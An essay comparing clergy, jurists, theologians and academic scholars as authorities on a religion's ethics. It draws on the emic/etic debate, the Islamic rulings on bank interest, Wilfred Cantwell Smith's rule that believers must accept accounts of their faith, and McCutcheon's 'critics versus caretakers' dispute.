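# Clergy, jurists and academic scholars as rival authorities on a religion's ethics

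## What clergy, jurists, theologians and scholars of religion each do

A religion's ethics consists of the teachings about right and wrong conduct that its texts, teachers and institutions have handed down. An outsider can learn about them from people who teach or issue rulings within the religion, such as priests, rabbis and muftis (Muslim jurists who answer questions of religious law), or from university scholars who study it using historical, linguistic or social-scientific methods. The two groups often give different answers, sometimes because they disagree and sometimes because they are answering different questions.

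Companies that build AI chatbots now face the same choice of authority, because users ask chatbots what a religion permits and someone has to decide which answers count as correct. The companies that consulted religious advisers in 2026 had to choose whom to invite, and a bishop would have given them different advice from a historian of Christianity.

### Training, employers and tasks

A pastor or priest usually trains at a seminary, is paid by a congregation or a church, and leads worship, preaches and counsels. The ethical part of the job is mostly advising particular people, and a good parish priest need not know much about how the church's moral teaching developed. A monk or nun trains by living under a rule, which for Buddhists is the Vinaya, the code of monastic discipline. Monks and nuns may also follow their rule for forty years without ever asking who wrote it.

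Jurists matter most in Islam and Judaism, where much of ethics takes the form of law. They study legal texts for years, at an institution such as al-Azhar in Cairo or at a yeshiva (a school of Talmudic study), and then tell people what the law requires. Communities, courts and governments employ them. So do banks, as the economist Mahmoud El-Gamal stresses in *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance* (2003). Many of the "scholars" on the banks' religious boards hold no formal degree in the relevant branch of Islamic law.

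Theologians and scholars of religion can work in the same university, but they do different jobs. The theologian reasons about what a faith's claims mean and what follows from them, usually as a believer arguing with other believers. The scholar of religion, who may or may not share the faith, tries to describe and explain it. George Chryssides, who studies Jehovah's Witnesses and other new religious movements, said in an interview (Chryssides and Cotter's *The Insider/Outsider Problem*, 2012) that scholars like him are, in a sense, "not interested in truth". His job is to represent the Witnesses accurately, and he treats whether their beliefs are true as a separate question. The Witnesses see it differently, and their city overseer occasionally takes him aside to express concern that he is "still not yet in the truth".

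One person may hold several of these roles. Chryssides is a Christian, though he points out that this does not make him an insider to Eastern Orthodoxy or the Salvation Army. Belonging to a religion also does not guarantee knowledge of it. Members of the Unification Church have asked him how he knew things about them that they did not. He shows his drafts to the people he writes about, but he rejects the old rule that the believer is always right. A Jehovah's Witness could, for example, give him the wrong date for the annual memorial.

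### Emic and etic accounts

Scholars often sort descriptions of a religion into *emic* and *etic*, terms that the American linguist Kenneth Pike coined in the 1950s by shortening *phonemic* and *phonetic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020, *Emic and etic*). Pike had mixed roles himself, as a university linguist who also worked for a missionary organisation that translated the Bible. Phonetics classifies the speech sounds of all languages by one scheme, so French *cher* and English *sheep* begin with the same symbol. Phonemics covers the differences of sound that matter to the speakers of a single language. English speakers hear *rip* and *lip* as two words, so /r/ and /l/ are separate phonemes in English. They hear *great* as the same word whether a Scot or a Londoner says it, although the two pronounce the *r* differently.

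Pike extended the idea from sounds to behaviour in general. In an etic account, the observer sorts what people do by categories drawn up beforehand for comparing cultures. In an emic account, the observer uses the distinctions that matter to the people themselves, whether or not they are aware of drawing them. For example, two members of a parliament may make the same statement word for word, one to pass a bill and the other to stall it. These are the same act in an etic account but two different acts in an emic one.

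An emic account of Hindu or Catholic ethics is an observer's reconstruction of how insiders see things, though many writers have used "emic" to mean "what the insider says". The observer can get it wrong. Phonemics works similarly: English speakers who never confuse *rip* with *lip* usually cannot set out the phonemic system of English, so a linguist has to work it out by trying pairs of words on them. Insiders can write an emic account too, but only by stepping back and examining how their own community sees things. Mostowlansky and Rota therefore class both emic and etic accounts as the work of observers, and cite Steven Sutcliffe's remark that the distinction concerns how someone constructs the knowledge, not who does it. A bishop's sermon is material for an emic account of Catholic ethics but is not itself such an account.

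The anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted Pike's terms but objected to how Pike used them. Pike treated etic categories as a starting point, which the analyst would gradually replace with the categories of the people under study. Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, replied that etic analysis has its own aim, which is to explain what people do in terms that a community of scientific observers can check, even if the people themselves would reject the explanation. He still thought that observers needed to ask people about their behavior. In a small Brazilian town he saw children come to school wearing one shoe, from which an observer could reasonably have inferred that they preferred to go barefoot. Children and parents told him that two shoes were better, and that siblings were sharing a pair to save money.

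Asking people what they do also has limits. Mostowlansky and Rota describe Harris's research in southern India, where Hindu norms forbid the slaughter of cattle. Farmers told him that they fed all calves alike and that males died more often because they were weaker. Many more males did die, in a district that had no use for male draught animals, and Harris concluded that the farmers were starving them by pulling them off their mothers' teats. The death rates alone would fit the farmers' explanation just as well, so his case depends on the economics and on how the farmers handled suckling calves. If he was right, a priest who says that Hinduism forbids killing cattle and an anthropologist who says that Hindu farmers cull them can both be correct.

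Pike replied that scholars' etic categories are just the emic categories of one more community, their own. Harris thought this view would end all hope of a science of social life. One can accept Pike's point without giving up that hope. Outsiders ask their questions in terms of "religion" and "ethics", but not every tradition has used these words to sort its own teachings.

Clifford Geertz, an anthropologist who worked in Java, Bali and Morocco, preferred a distinction of degree, which he borrowed from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. In Geertz (1974), *From the Native's Point of View*, an "experience-near" concept is one that people would use without effort to describe what they and their fellows feel, think or see, while an "experience-distant" concept is one that specialists use for their own purposes. "Love" is an experience-near concept and "object cathexis" an experience-distant one.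 "Nirvana" is near for Buddhists, but "religion" may be distant for most peoples in the world. A good interpretation needs both kinds, because near concepts alone would produce "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a witch" and distant concepts alone would produce one written by a geometer. Geertz also mentioned priests in passing as specialists, alongside ethnographers and analysts, which counts against treating clergy simply as insiders. A jurist who explains a savings account as a silent partnership may be as far from the saver's own way of thinking as an economist is.

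### Describing, interpreting and binding

Describing what a tradition has taught, interpreting what its teaching implies for a matter that older authorities never faced, and issuing a binding ruling are three different acts. A binding ruling gives adherents a reason to act because the authority has ruled, whether or not they agree with it. Learning alone does not give someone the power to issue such a ruling. A historian may know the whole record of a church's teaching on usury and still be unable to oblige any of its members, whereas a bishop can oblige them even if mistaken about the history.

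Expert authority is the standing to be believed about a subject because one knows it well, and binding authority is the standing to create reasons to act. The two are easy to tell apart in ordinary law. Suppose a lawyer tells a client that he ought to pay £80 in income tax. He should believe her because she knows the tax code, but he owes the money because of the code and would owe it even if she had said nothing.

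That example comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who noticed how often people state norms they do not hold. In a passage quoted in McBride's *Detached Statements* (2017), Raz imagines telling a vegetarian friend at a dinner party, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz is not a vegetarian and sees no reason against eating the dish, and his friend knows that. Raz is stating what one ought to do from a vegetarian's point of view, which he called making a *detached* statement. Another vegetarian could use the same words to make a *committed* statement.

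In Raz's second example, an Orthodox Jew who knows little rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it what he should do, and the friend tells him. Both understand that the Catholic does not believe this law binds him, or even his Jewish friend. The vegetarian already knew the norm and needed a fact about the dish, whereas here the expert supplies the norm itself.

Philosophers disagree about what such detached statements assert. McBride reads them as saying "you ought to see to it that, if you intend to follow Orthodox law, you do this". The "ought" governs the whole conditional, so the listener can satisfy it by doing the act or by giving up the intention. He rejects the more obvious paraphrase, "if you intend to follow Orthodox law, you ought to do this", because anyone with the intention would then really be under the obligation. Merely intending something cannot create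 a duty to do it, just as intending to be a serial killer creates no duty to murder. The legal philosopher Duarte d'Almeida, whom McBride cites as an opponent, thinks detached statements are "either pointless or uninformative".

If McBride is right, the Catholic's advice can be true or false, depending partly on what rabbinical law requires, which is a matter of fact. This is the best argument for consulting outsiders about a religion's ethics, but McBride himself points out that finding out what the law requires can take interpretation, and interpretation can take moral judgement. The Catholic can report settled law as well as a rabbi can, but where the law is unsettled he has to say which reading is better, and his Jewish friend may fairly wonder how much of the answer comes from the Catholic's own convictions.

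### Does Islam forbid fixed bank interest?

The Qur'an condemns *riba*, which translators usually render as usury. Most jurists hold that the ban covers bank interest. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Rulings on Usury-based Bank Transactions and Dealing with Islamic Banks* (1985) is the standard statement of that view. The Academy, a council of jurists from the member states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, ruled that any increase on a loan is riba, whether the parties agree on it at the start or the lender charges it later for extra time to pay. In its later *Resolution on the Problem of Arrears in Islamic Financial Institutions*, the Academy recalled a 1976 conference in Mecca at which more than three hundred jurists, economists and bankers had upheld the prohibition.

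Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi ruled differently in 1989, when he was mufti of Egypt, and again in 2002 as head of al-Azhar, this time with the support of al-Azhar's Islamic Research Institute. The chairman of a Cairo bank had asked for the second ruling. Gulf News' *Islamic finance Al Azhar's fatwa on fixed rate of return* reproduces his question, in which customers hand their savings to the bank, which invests them in "its legal transactions" and pays a return fixed in advance. The question therefore already described the bank's use of the money as lawful investment, which was a large part of what the institute had to decide. The institute replied that the depositor is an investor, the bank is his agent, and the two may fix the profit beforehand as a percentage of the capital. El-Gamal notes that this breaks the classical rules of the silent partnership, under which the parties divide whatever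 profit the business actually makes. He also notes that the drafters deliberately avoided the word "interest", but that the semi-official Egyptian press still announced that they had declared bank interest lawful. In January 2003 the Academy issued a rebuttal.

The two bodies of trained jurists conflict here, but their disagreement is narrower than it was reported to be. Tantawi and his colleagues condemned interest-bearing loans as firmly as the Academy did. The two bodies disagree about whether a deposit is a loan to the bank or capital entrusted to an agent, and about whether an agent may promise a fixed return. As a result, one permits a Muslim to keep his savings account and the other forbids it.

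Historical scholarship traces where a religious ruling came from and how it was received. El-Gamal, an economist drawing on historians' work, traces the permissive view back to Ebusuud Efendi, mufti of Istanbul from 1545 to 1574, who defended interest-taking by pious foundations as a practical necessity. Sultan Suleyman sanctioned the opinion, but most scholars in the Arab world rejected it. This history doesn't determine what a saver in Cairo should do, but it is relevant to claims that jurists and commentators make about the past. The Gulf News commentator described the 2002 ruling as a major shift from a position that had stood since the advent of Islam. That is a fair report of the majority view, but it leaves out Ebusuud and Tantawi's own ruling of 1989.

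El-Gamal also criticizes both sides. He faults the Egyptian institute for ignoring that banks lend most of their depositors' money at interest, which the institute's own jurists condemn. He faults the Academy's side for approving "Islamic" products whose rates follow a London benchmark interest rate and which any business student would class as interest-based debt. Both criticisms have force if contracts are judged by their economic substance. But a jurist could accept all his figures and reply that what matters in law is the contract's form. They would then disagree about a norm, which no further fact could settle. El-Gamal also proposes a compromise between the rulings. In doing so, the economist is offering an interpretation of Islamic law that nobody is obliged to follow.

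Each party had something at stake. Governments appoint the councils' members, Islamic banks pay many of the jurists who condemn ordinary interest, and both Egyptian rulings came when the government was worried about low savings. These interests are reasons to check the arguments, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

A survey could establish how many Muslims hold interest-bearing accounts, but the number would contradict neither ruling, because a prohibition can stand while people ignore it. The jurists plainly assumed that many Muslims held such accounts. In 1985 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy urged governments to encourage Islamic banks so that a Muslim need not live in contradiction between his faith and "the realities of life". IslamOnline's *Muslim World League's Decision Regarding Riba* records that in March 1986 a separate academy under the Muslim World League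 considered the spread of interest-dealing banks and the lack of alternatives. A survey of what Muslims *believe* their religion permits would come closer to challenging the rulings. Believers can be mistaken about their own law, but El-Gamal lists public support among the things that give a jurist authority, so lay opinion has some influence on whose ruling counts.

A fatwa, the mufti's answer, is normally advisory, and Islamic law has its own rules about who may give one. A Pakistani religious appeal court dismissed Tantawi's earlier fatwa as "the solitary opinion of Dr. Tantawi of Egypt". Unlike Tantawi, the court could give orders, and it ruled against interest, but Pakistan's Supreme Court later overruled it. The Supreme Court's decision changed what Pakistani law required of banks but did not settle the jurists' question about the Qur'an.

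## The rule that believers must accept what is said of their religion

Wilfred Cantwell Smith argued in *Comparative Religion* (1959) that believers have the final say on whether a scholar's account captures what their religion means to them, though not on factual details such as dates. He wrote that no statement about a religion is valid "unless it can be acknowledged by that ...". Smith had taught Islamic history in Lahore and by then directed an institute of Islamic studies at McGill University in Montreal. He had noticed that Muslims and Buddhists were reading Western scholars' books about them, often with resentment.

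### What the rule covers

Smith used "religion" to mean the faith in people's hearts. He classed symbols, institutions, doctrines and practices as externals, and he allowed that a diligent outsider may discover things about them that believers do not know and may refuse to accept. The believer has an advantage only in knowing what the externals mean to her. Smith reasoned that because her piety is the faith under study, a scholar whose description she cannot recognise has described something else.

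Smith also argued that a living Muslim can speak with authority only about the present, because religions change, though few believers recognise it. He added in a footnote that such a Muslim has final authority only for himself. Believers' approval does not make a statement true, in Smith's view, because a writer can "flatter or beguile" his readers. The statement must also satisfy the most rigorous academic standards. He did not require scholars to use the believers' own vocabulary. He reported that some Muslims had privately conceded that Kenneth Cragg, a Christian cleric, had explained Islam to Christians better than any modern Muslim had.

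Smith called the rule an "experimental control". Scholars cannot observe what a rite or a creed means to people. They have to infer it from texts, art and conduct, and can be wrong without anyone noticing. Egyptologists had criticised one of Smith's favourite books, Henri Frankfort's reconstruction of ancient Egyptian religion, for going beyond the data, but no ancient Egyptians were alive to say whether Frankfort was right. A scholar of Islam, by contrast, can ask Muslims whether they recognise an interpretation. Smith also wanted scholars to check what believers told them against texts and other evidence.

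Smith built this check into the institute at McGill, where by policy half the teachers and half the students were Muslims. *Wilfred Cantwell Smith's Concept of Faith* (Stevens, 1985) reports that other writers came to call the rule "Smith's method of verification". The name overstates the rule, because on Smith's own account believers' acceptance of a statement does not verify it, though their rejection counts against it.

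### Four kinds of sentence about Islam

The rule works best for claims about what a doctrine means to Muslims. For example, a scholar might write that Muslims recite the *shahada*, the profession that there is no god but God and that Muhammad is his messenger, mainly to set themselves apart from Christians. If Muslims of many kinds replied that they were thinking about God when they recited it, the scholar would have good reason to withdraw the claim.

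Smith did not always follow his own advice. In *The Faith of Other Men* (1963), a book made from his radio talks, he explained the shahada partly through an interpretation he chose because he found it attractive, though he admitted it was not widespread even among Muslim mystics. Stevens complains that this is hardly seeing the matter through Muslim eyes. In the same talks Smith described a Burmese village rite in which boys re-enact the Buddha's departure from home, and asked "who can tell" what it means to an educated man who remembers it years later. The critic R. D. Baird answered that this was precisely the point. Smith had given a better answer in 1959, which was to ask the man, though the man might find it hard to say.

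Believers are no better placed than anyone else to say when a text was compiled. Suppose a historian dates the written Qur'an to a particular decade from manuscripts. Muslims may dispute the date, and may be right, but they would have to show it with evidence from manuscripts and early reports, as anyone else would.

Careful wording can sometimes satisfy everyone. Montgomery Watt, a biographer of Muhammad, wrote "the Qur'an says" rather than "God says" or "Muhammad says" so that historians, Muslims and Christians could all read him without objecting. Smith admired this and thought Watt had transcended the disagreement. Watt claimed only to have avoided it, which seems more accurate, because the phrase leaves open whose words are being quoted.

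It is harder to tell whether the rule applies to claims about why a practice arose. A historian might argue that Ebusuud, the Ottoman mufti, defended interest-taking mainly to please the sultan. Ebusuud is dead and cannot accept or reject that claim, and by Smith's own limit today's Muslims cannot speak for him. Believers can say why they follow a living practice, but their reasons are often poor evidence of how it began. A Muslim may say that she fasts in Ramadan because God commanded it. A historian who traces the fast to older customs does not dispute that this is why she fasts, but she may well feel contradicted about where the fast came from.

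The rule is hardest to apply to the kind of statement outsiders most often want, such as "Islam forbids a fixed return on bank deposits". Smith put doctrines among the externals, so an outsider can establish that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and al-Azhar's research institute disagree about such deposits. But an outsider who writes that Islam forbids the return takes a side between the two councils. Muslims hold both views, and on Smith's account none of them has final authority for anyone else.

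### Which believers have to agree

Smith left this open, calling the relation between one person's faith and the community's a "subtle question" and putting it off to a later set of lectures. Earlier, in a 1943 book, he had defined a Muslim broadly, as any person who calls himself one, as Stevens notes.

If every such person must agree, almost no statement would pass, because a determined enquirer can usually find someone who objects. The sentence about deposits fails, and so does Smith's own account of Islam. Smith argued that religions have no essence and that scholars should stop using "religion" as a noun. The Muslim scholar Ismail Raji al-Faruqi replied that, to his knowledge, no Muslim had ever before denied that Islam has an essence. He described it as a coherent system of truths and imperatives with God at its centre. Smith could have answered that he was discussing scholars' concepts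 and not anyone's faith, but a believer who thinks God gave the system will not easily separate the two.

Requiring most believers to agree is more practical, because researchers can use a survey to find out whether they do. The rule suits a statement like "Muslims regard the Qur'an as the word of God", but it is less fair to minorities. Some educated Muslims disparaged village Islam as not the real Islam, but Smith held that the historian "takes a religion as he finds it". Under a majority rule, whether the villagers' practices belonged to Islam would depend on how many villagers there were. A majority of Muslims could accept a statement that began "Muslims in these villages believe", but the villagers themselves should be asked whether it is right.

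If the rule requires only one believer's agreement, nearly any description of a religion will satisfy it. Huston Smith, another scholar of religion, asked learned members of several faiths to read chapters of his textbook *The Religions of Man* (1958). This was a sensible precaution, but a bad author can find friendly readers too. Smith also quoted a publisher's claim, on the jacket of a different book, that exponents of four religions had "accepted enthusiastically" the author's picture of their faiths, though he allowed for some exaggeration by the publisher.

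The rule could instead require the agreement of authorised believers, those with standing to speak for the religion. Many outsiders unknowingly adopt this reading when they telephone an imam or a rabbi. But they have to know beforehand who has that authority, which is often what the believers are arguing about. The Academy would accept the sentence about deposits and the institute of 2002 would reject it, so the choice of judge would decide the matter.

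### Lincoln's objection

Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religions at the University of Chicago, distrusts authorised speakers for another reason. His *Theses on Method* (Lincoln 1996), a set of thirteen short propositions about his discipline, defines religious speakers as those who claim eternal authority for what they say about eternal things. Historians, by contrast, speak fallibly about temporal things and base their authority on criticism. Lincoln argues that historians should therefore ask of any religious statement who is speaking, to whom and with what interests, and who wins or loses if the audience is persuaded.

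Lincoln does not mention Smith, but his thirteenth thesis comes close to denying Smith's rule. He says that scholars who let the people they study "define the terms in which they will be understood" have stopped being scholars. They may have become friends or advocates, which he considers respectable, or cheerleaders, which he considers less so. Smith, however, let scholars choose their own terms and asked only that believers assent to the result.

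Smith and Lincoln still conflict over explanations that believers would reject. A historian might conclude, for example, that certain jurists condemned ordinary interest partly because Islamic banks were paying them. The jurists would reject that conclusion, and Lincoln would publish it anyway. Smith might have classed the payments as external history, but a jurist's motives are surely part of what the ruling means to him. Lincoln has the better argument here, because a person's denial that money influenced him is weak evidence that it did not.

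In his eighth thesis, he argues that scholars mistake the dominant fraction of a group, by sex, age, class or caste, for the whole group, and so attribute that fraction's views to everyone. He cites the definition of Hinduism from texts by Brahmins, the priestly caste, and of the religion of the Nuer, a people of what is now South Sudan, from the statements of male elders. Scholars who work this way, he says, repeat their informants' misrepresentations. Smith's arrangement at McGill ran the same risk, since the Muslims available to check a sentence were university teachers and students.

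This is a strong objection to consulting only authorised believers but a weaker one to consulting believers at all, because the obvious way to find out whether the elders have misrepresented the women is to talk to the women. Smith would have approved of that.

### Fitzgerald's reply

Tim Fitzgerald, of the University of Stirling, confirmed by email that Lincoln still stood by the theses, then answered them one by one in *Bruce Lincoln's "Theses on Method"* (2006). Fitzgerald complains that Lincoln questions everything except his own categories. "Religion" is an English word with a history, and people have used it in many ways. Yet Lincoln, in Fitzgerald's view, announces what it means and how sharply it differs from historical scholarship without giving the historical evidence he demands of others.

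Fitzgerald then applies the eighth thesis to missionaries and professors at prestigious universities. He says that they too are a dominant fraction, and that they have mistaken their own division of life into religious and secular for a fact of nature. The Nuer elders presumably spoke no English and had no idea what "religion" meant. In his view, the anthropologist created "Nuer religion" with the elders' unwitting help.

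Fitzgerald's argument goes too far if it means that nobody may describe people using a category they lack. Inflation still raises prices for villagers who have no word for it. But Fitzgerald has found a gap in both Smith's rule and Lincoln's theses. A believer could agree with every sentence in a book about her religion without having had any say in what the author counted as religion.

Fitzgerald's reply to the thirteenth thesis concerns power. If he misrepresents Lincoln, Lincoln can correct him in print, and Lincoln did publish an answer, *Concessions, Confessions, Clarifications, Ripostes* (2007). Most Iraqis cannot answer an American newspaper or an influential scholar this way. Fitzgerald imagines a writer who defines mullahs as religious and religion as separate from politics, and who concludes that a mullah active in politics must be a fraud, whatever the mullah protests in Arabic,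 Urdu or Persian. He does not accuse Lincoln of this mistake, but people do make it. Smith's rule would expose it, because the mullah could say that he had never accepted the separation.

A later interview with Lincoln prompted a similar worry from Urban, who asked in *The Last Word…?* whether scholars can have a serious conversation with anyone if they always have the last word. These are good reasons to hear the mullah's objections before publishing, but not to let him veto a sentence that withstands them.

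### Can a sceptic understand what a believer means?

Smith's rule assumes that a scholar who does not share a faith can understand it well enough to write something for believers to judge. But the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1964) argued in *Is Understanding Religion Compatible with Believing?* that a sceptic and a believer must understand each other even to disagree, which requires shared concepts. Two people can share a concept and still disagree about some of its applications. But having a concept means being able to use it correctly, so if they disagreed in every judgement that used it, nothing would show that they had the same concept. A sceptic who rejects everything a believer says about God may therefore not be rejecting what the believer believes.

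MacIntyre, who later became a Catholic, answered no to the question in his title. He argued that believers could keep their claims intelligible only by protecting them from any possible refutation, which left the claims empty. One can accept his point about concepts without accepting that conclusion.

In ethics, an outsider can often meet MacIntyre's condition of shared judgements, because these may be judgements about what falls under a concept. An atheist economist and a Cairo jurist can agree that a loan repaid with a fixed addition is riba, or usury, though only the jurist thinks it is a sin. *Wittgensteinian Fideism* similarly argues that a deep understanding of religion requires a participant's grasp of how people use its language, but not belief. Holiness would be a harder case than riba, because a sceptic may not consider anything holy.

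MacIntyre's argument also suggests that believers' assent can test whether a scholar understands a concept. If Muslims keep rejecting an outsider's plainest examples of riba, he has probably misunderstood the word. If they accept those examples but disagree with one another about bank deposits, he has probably understood it and found a real dispute.

### The rule as a check for errors

When a believer rejects a scholar's account of her religion, he should re-examine it, and how he does so depends on what she rejects. If she says that a doctrine does not mean to her what he says it means, he should normally accept her word, at least about her own understanding. If she disputes a date, he should recheck the documents. If she rejects his explanation of how a practice arose, he should find out whether she knows something he has missed, and he may keep the explanation if she does not.

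Believers' acceptance of a description does not rule out flattery, or mistakes they share with the scholar. Asking believers of different sexes, classes and schools of law makes shared mistakes less likely and reveals disagreements that a single informant would have hidden. When believers disagree about what their religion forbids, the scholar has often written "Islam" where he should have named particular jurists. Members of both councils could accept the sentence "Most jurists forbid a fixed return on deposits, but al-Azhar's institute permits it," although a saver in Cairo would still have to choose which ruling to follow.

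## Whether scholars of religion should protect or criticise what they study

A scholar who has described a religion accurately, and has checked the description with believers, must still decide whether to speak up for it. Russell McCutcheon, of the University of Alabama, thinks that his colleagues do so far too readily. *Critics Not Caretakers*, his 2001 book of essays, takes its title from a phrase of Burton Mack's, another scholar of religion. A *caretaker*, in McCutcheon's sense, conveys a religion's meaning and worth to the public. A *critic* explains how people use religious claims to give institutions and customs authority. The critic need not be hostile, and would ask the same questions about a national myth. McCutcheon had made the case earlier in *A default of critical intelligence?* (1997), which "stirred up a storm", as Henking recalls in *Who is the Public Intellectual?*

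### The argument for critics

McCutcheon begins *More Than a Shapeless Beast*, the opening essay of the first edition, by tracing the view that religion is something inside the person to the German thinker Friedrich Schleiermacher. In the late eighteenth century, when many educated people dismissed religion as superstition, Schleiermacher defended it as a deep inner feeling. Later writers also located religion within the person, including Wilfred Cantwell Smith with his "faith in transcendence". McCutcheon says this is still the dominant view among scholars.

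McCutcheon thinks that if religion is a feeling nobody else can observe, scholars can do little more than describe its outward expressions, such as rites and symbols, and sympathise. They can also use the feeling to explain other things without having to explain the feeling itself. For example, Martin Marty, whom McCutcheon calls perhaps the best-known scholar of religion in the United States, wrote of religious impulses that move people to kill or to heal, and McCutcheon wants to know where those impulses come from.

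He answers that people learn religious feelings from one another, and quotes the rock singer John Mellencamp, who sang that he was "taught to fear Jesus in a small town". If society produces these feelings, scholars can study religion as ordinary social behaviour. By telling stories about gods and the origin of the world, people settle who belongs to the group and who gets what, and the critic shows how. On this view, scholars also need to explain the behaviour of a theologian who says that a rite expresses a deep truth.

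In McCutcheon's account, the critic studies how people make their society's arrangements look inevitable. McCutcheon thinks appeals to religious experience are perhaps the most effective way anyone has found to slip from what is to what ought to be. A scholar who recommends a religion's way of life therefore takes part in the activity she set out to study.

The early steps of this argument are more convincing than the last. People have to hear of Jesus before they can fear him, but a learned fear can still cause things. Marty was therefore right that religious feelings move people, though he stopped there too soon. Some scholars resist even this much. Paul Bramadat, who studies and practises yoga, accepts that social forces shape spiritual experiences but doubts that such experiences are "entirely reducible to facts". In *Against the Wind* (American Religion, 2025), McCutcheon complains that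 Bramadat treats society as shaping the experiences but not causing them. Yet McCutcheon himself says that a scholar's theory reduces religion only within the terms of that theory, and cannot show what religion really is. Bramadat could accept that as a rule for research and keep his doubts in his own yoga practice.

This account of causes does not show that scholars should avoid making recommendations. A historian can explain how a rule arose and also think it a good rule. McCutcheon needs a separate argument that scholars should not make recommendations, and he offers one about credentials.

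### What a doctorate authorises

*Religion Scholar Versus Advocate* (McCutcheon and Kessler 2013) is a discussion of whether scholars should take sides on moral questions. Michael Kessler asked why a critical scholar could not work out a theory of justice and then judge governments by it. McCutcheon replied that a scholar could, but would have to defend her definition of justice against rival ones, and would then be one social critic among many. In his experience, scholars usually don't offer that defence. He compared them to Euthyphro, who tells Socrates in Plato's dialogue that piety is doing what he is doing.

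McCutcheon called the problem "misplaced authority". A doctorate in molecular biology gives nobody special insight into why someone bombed the Boston Marathon. He said his own doctorate makes him an authority on the English-speaking study of religion and its theories. He reads neither Korean nor Japanese, so he would not claim authority even on how scholars study religion in Korea or Japan, and he saw no reason for anyone to consult him on how everyone ought to live. He said he had plenty of views about peace and poverty, but kept them to himself because his doctorate did not make them better than his readers'.

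This is a good argument against presenting a moral opinion as a research finding, but a weaker one against saying what a tradition's ethics implies. A specialist in medieval Christian ethics is trained to say what certain theologians thought about forgiveness and which of their conclusions followed from their premises. That training gives her authority on their reasoning, but not on whether her neighbour should forgive his brother.

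Kessler also asked whether scholars should clear up misconceptions about religions. McCutcheon replied, "According to whom?" Evangelical students in Tennessee, Missouri and Alabama had told him that Catholics are not Christians. He thought that correcting them would mean enforcing one orthodoxy against another, and he preferred to study how people draw such lines. He is right about that example, because the students knew that Catholics call themselves Christians and were rejecting that claim. But a student who said that the Catholic Church denies the Trinity would be mistaken, as the Church's creeds show, and a professor could correct him without deciding who counts as a Christian.

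The two men then discussed a labour dispute. In 2012 several prominent scholars wrote to the boards of the American Academy of Religion and the Society of Biblical Literature about union rights at a Hyatt hotel that was to host their annual meeting, claiming a "moral responsibility" to intervene. The boards kept the contract because cancelling would cost too much, but they promised to tell members about the boycott and formed a committee to plan a session on religion and labour. McCutcheon thought that members had such responsibilities as citizens, if at all, and that their duties as members were professional ones, such as citing properly and not falsifying research.

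He suspected that people who want scholars to promote social change want only certain changes, and asked whether they would welcome a scholar who used a doctorate to campaign against gay marriage. The question is fair. A scholar who thinks her degree entitles her to defend a liberal reading of a religion should grant a conservative colleague the same right. Tite discussed the role of progressive politics in this debate in *Editor's Corner* (2015).

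Donald Wiebe, another strict critic, compares the study of religion to natural science in a passage that the Religious Studies Project's *Roundtable Critics or Caretakers* reproduces. He argues that scholars' knowledge may help with public problems, as physics helps engineers, but that applying it is a job for politicians, therapists and conflict managers. One difficulty is that a politician or therapist may know almost nothing about the religion in question, whereas engineers study a good deal of physics.

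### Replies to McCutcheon

Slater (2007) argued in *Can One Be a Critical Caretaker?* that McCutcheon's distinction between critics and caretakers is untenable, because a critical scholar of religion can also be a caretaker of it. A Catholic historian, for example, might write nine chapters showing how bishops used the duty to forgive to quiet complaints, and a tenth arguing that the duty, properly understood, gives bishops no such excuse. An atheist colleague could check the first nine chapters. McCutcheon's distinction works better for classifying statements than people, since he could accept this example and still say that the historian's doctorate gives authority only to those nine chapters.

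Atalia Omer, who writes on religion and conflict, likewise argued in 2011 that a critic can also be a caretaker. McCutcheon and Merinda Simmons responded to her, and she replied. The titles listed in Stewart's *A Logico-Indigenous Critique of Atalia Omer's Critical Caretaker Binary* (2018), including "Protective Parroting", suggest that the participants were losing patience by 2013.

A more basic objection is that no scholar works without values. In Boston University's *Key Issues in Religion* (2016), an ethicist named Miller claims that normative commitments make detached, impartial thinking possible. McCutcheon's own list of professional duties supports Miller, since a historian who refuses to fake a date is acting on a norm. *Critical Humanism and the Study of Religion*, a reply to critics of the book *Why Study Religion?*, attributes the field's hostility to value judgements to a sharp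 division between facts and values, though it concedes that the hostility has an understandable rationale. But McCutcheon can accept a commitment to honest dating without offering a view about whom to forgive.

The historian Robert Orsi thinks scholars should get closer to the people they study. His *Between Heaven and Earth* describes the relationships that American Catholics formed with the Virgin Mary and the saints, and places the scholar's work between belief and analysis. He calls saints and demons "real in experience and practice", in a passage that the Cushwa Center's *Seminar in American Religion* quotes, and admits that this will be too little reality for some readers and too much for others. In his essay *Doing Religious Studies with Your Whole Body* (2013), he complains about methods whose concepts are fixed before the scholar meets any new experience. This is a fair worry about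 a critic who has decided in advance that religion is a way of managing social identity. Orsi wants every graduate student in the field to spend a season among religious practitioners, reflecting on their own part in what happens. Gade (2013), in *Response to Orsi*, took this proposal as "more rhetorical than programmatic".

Orsi is wary of verdicts, so his closeness to what he studies does not simply make him a caretaker. When the scholar Prothero urged colleagues to add "a bit of judgment" to their expertise because readers want it, Orsi asked what that would imply about the moral and political grounds of scholarship. Suspending judgement can still favour the believer. According to Patheos, Richard Bushman, a Mormon biographer of Joseph Smith, sided with Orsi after critics complained that his faith had influenced the book. Bushman said he was only trying to understand how Smith saw himself.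 That is a legitimate aim, but a biography that goes no further leaves Smith's account of himself unchallenged. McCutcheon's *It's a Lie. There's No Truth in It! It's a Sin!*, whose subtitle refers to "the cost of saving others from themselves", directly criticises Orsi's *Between Heaven and Earth*.

The Religious Studies Project, a podcast, asked eight academics "Should Scholars of Religion be Critics or Caretakers?" and then invited McCutcheon to respond. The eight included the sociologists Eileen Barker and Grace Davie and Lincoln's opponent Timothy Fitzgerald. The producers reported that they disagreed about what the key terms meant as well as about the answer. In the follow-up roundtable, younger scholars wondered whether anyone who studies religion for a living is already a caretaker, and one asked whether scholars were supposed to be defence attorneys. They kept returning to a hypothetical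 religious group that abused children. McCutcheon's separation of scholar from citizen handles that case easily, because any citizen should report abuse and doing so takes no scholarly expertise. The separation helps much less when someone asks a scholar a moral question because of what she has studied.

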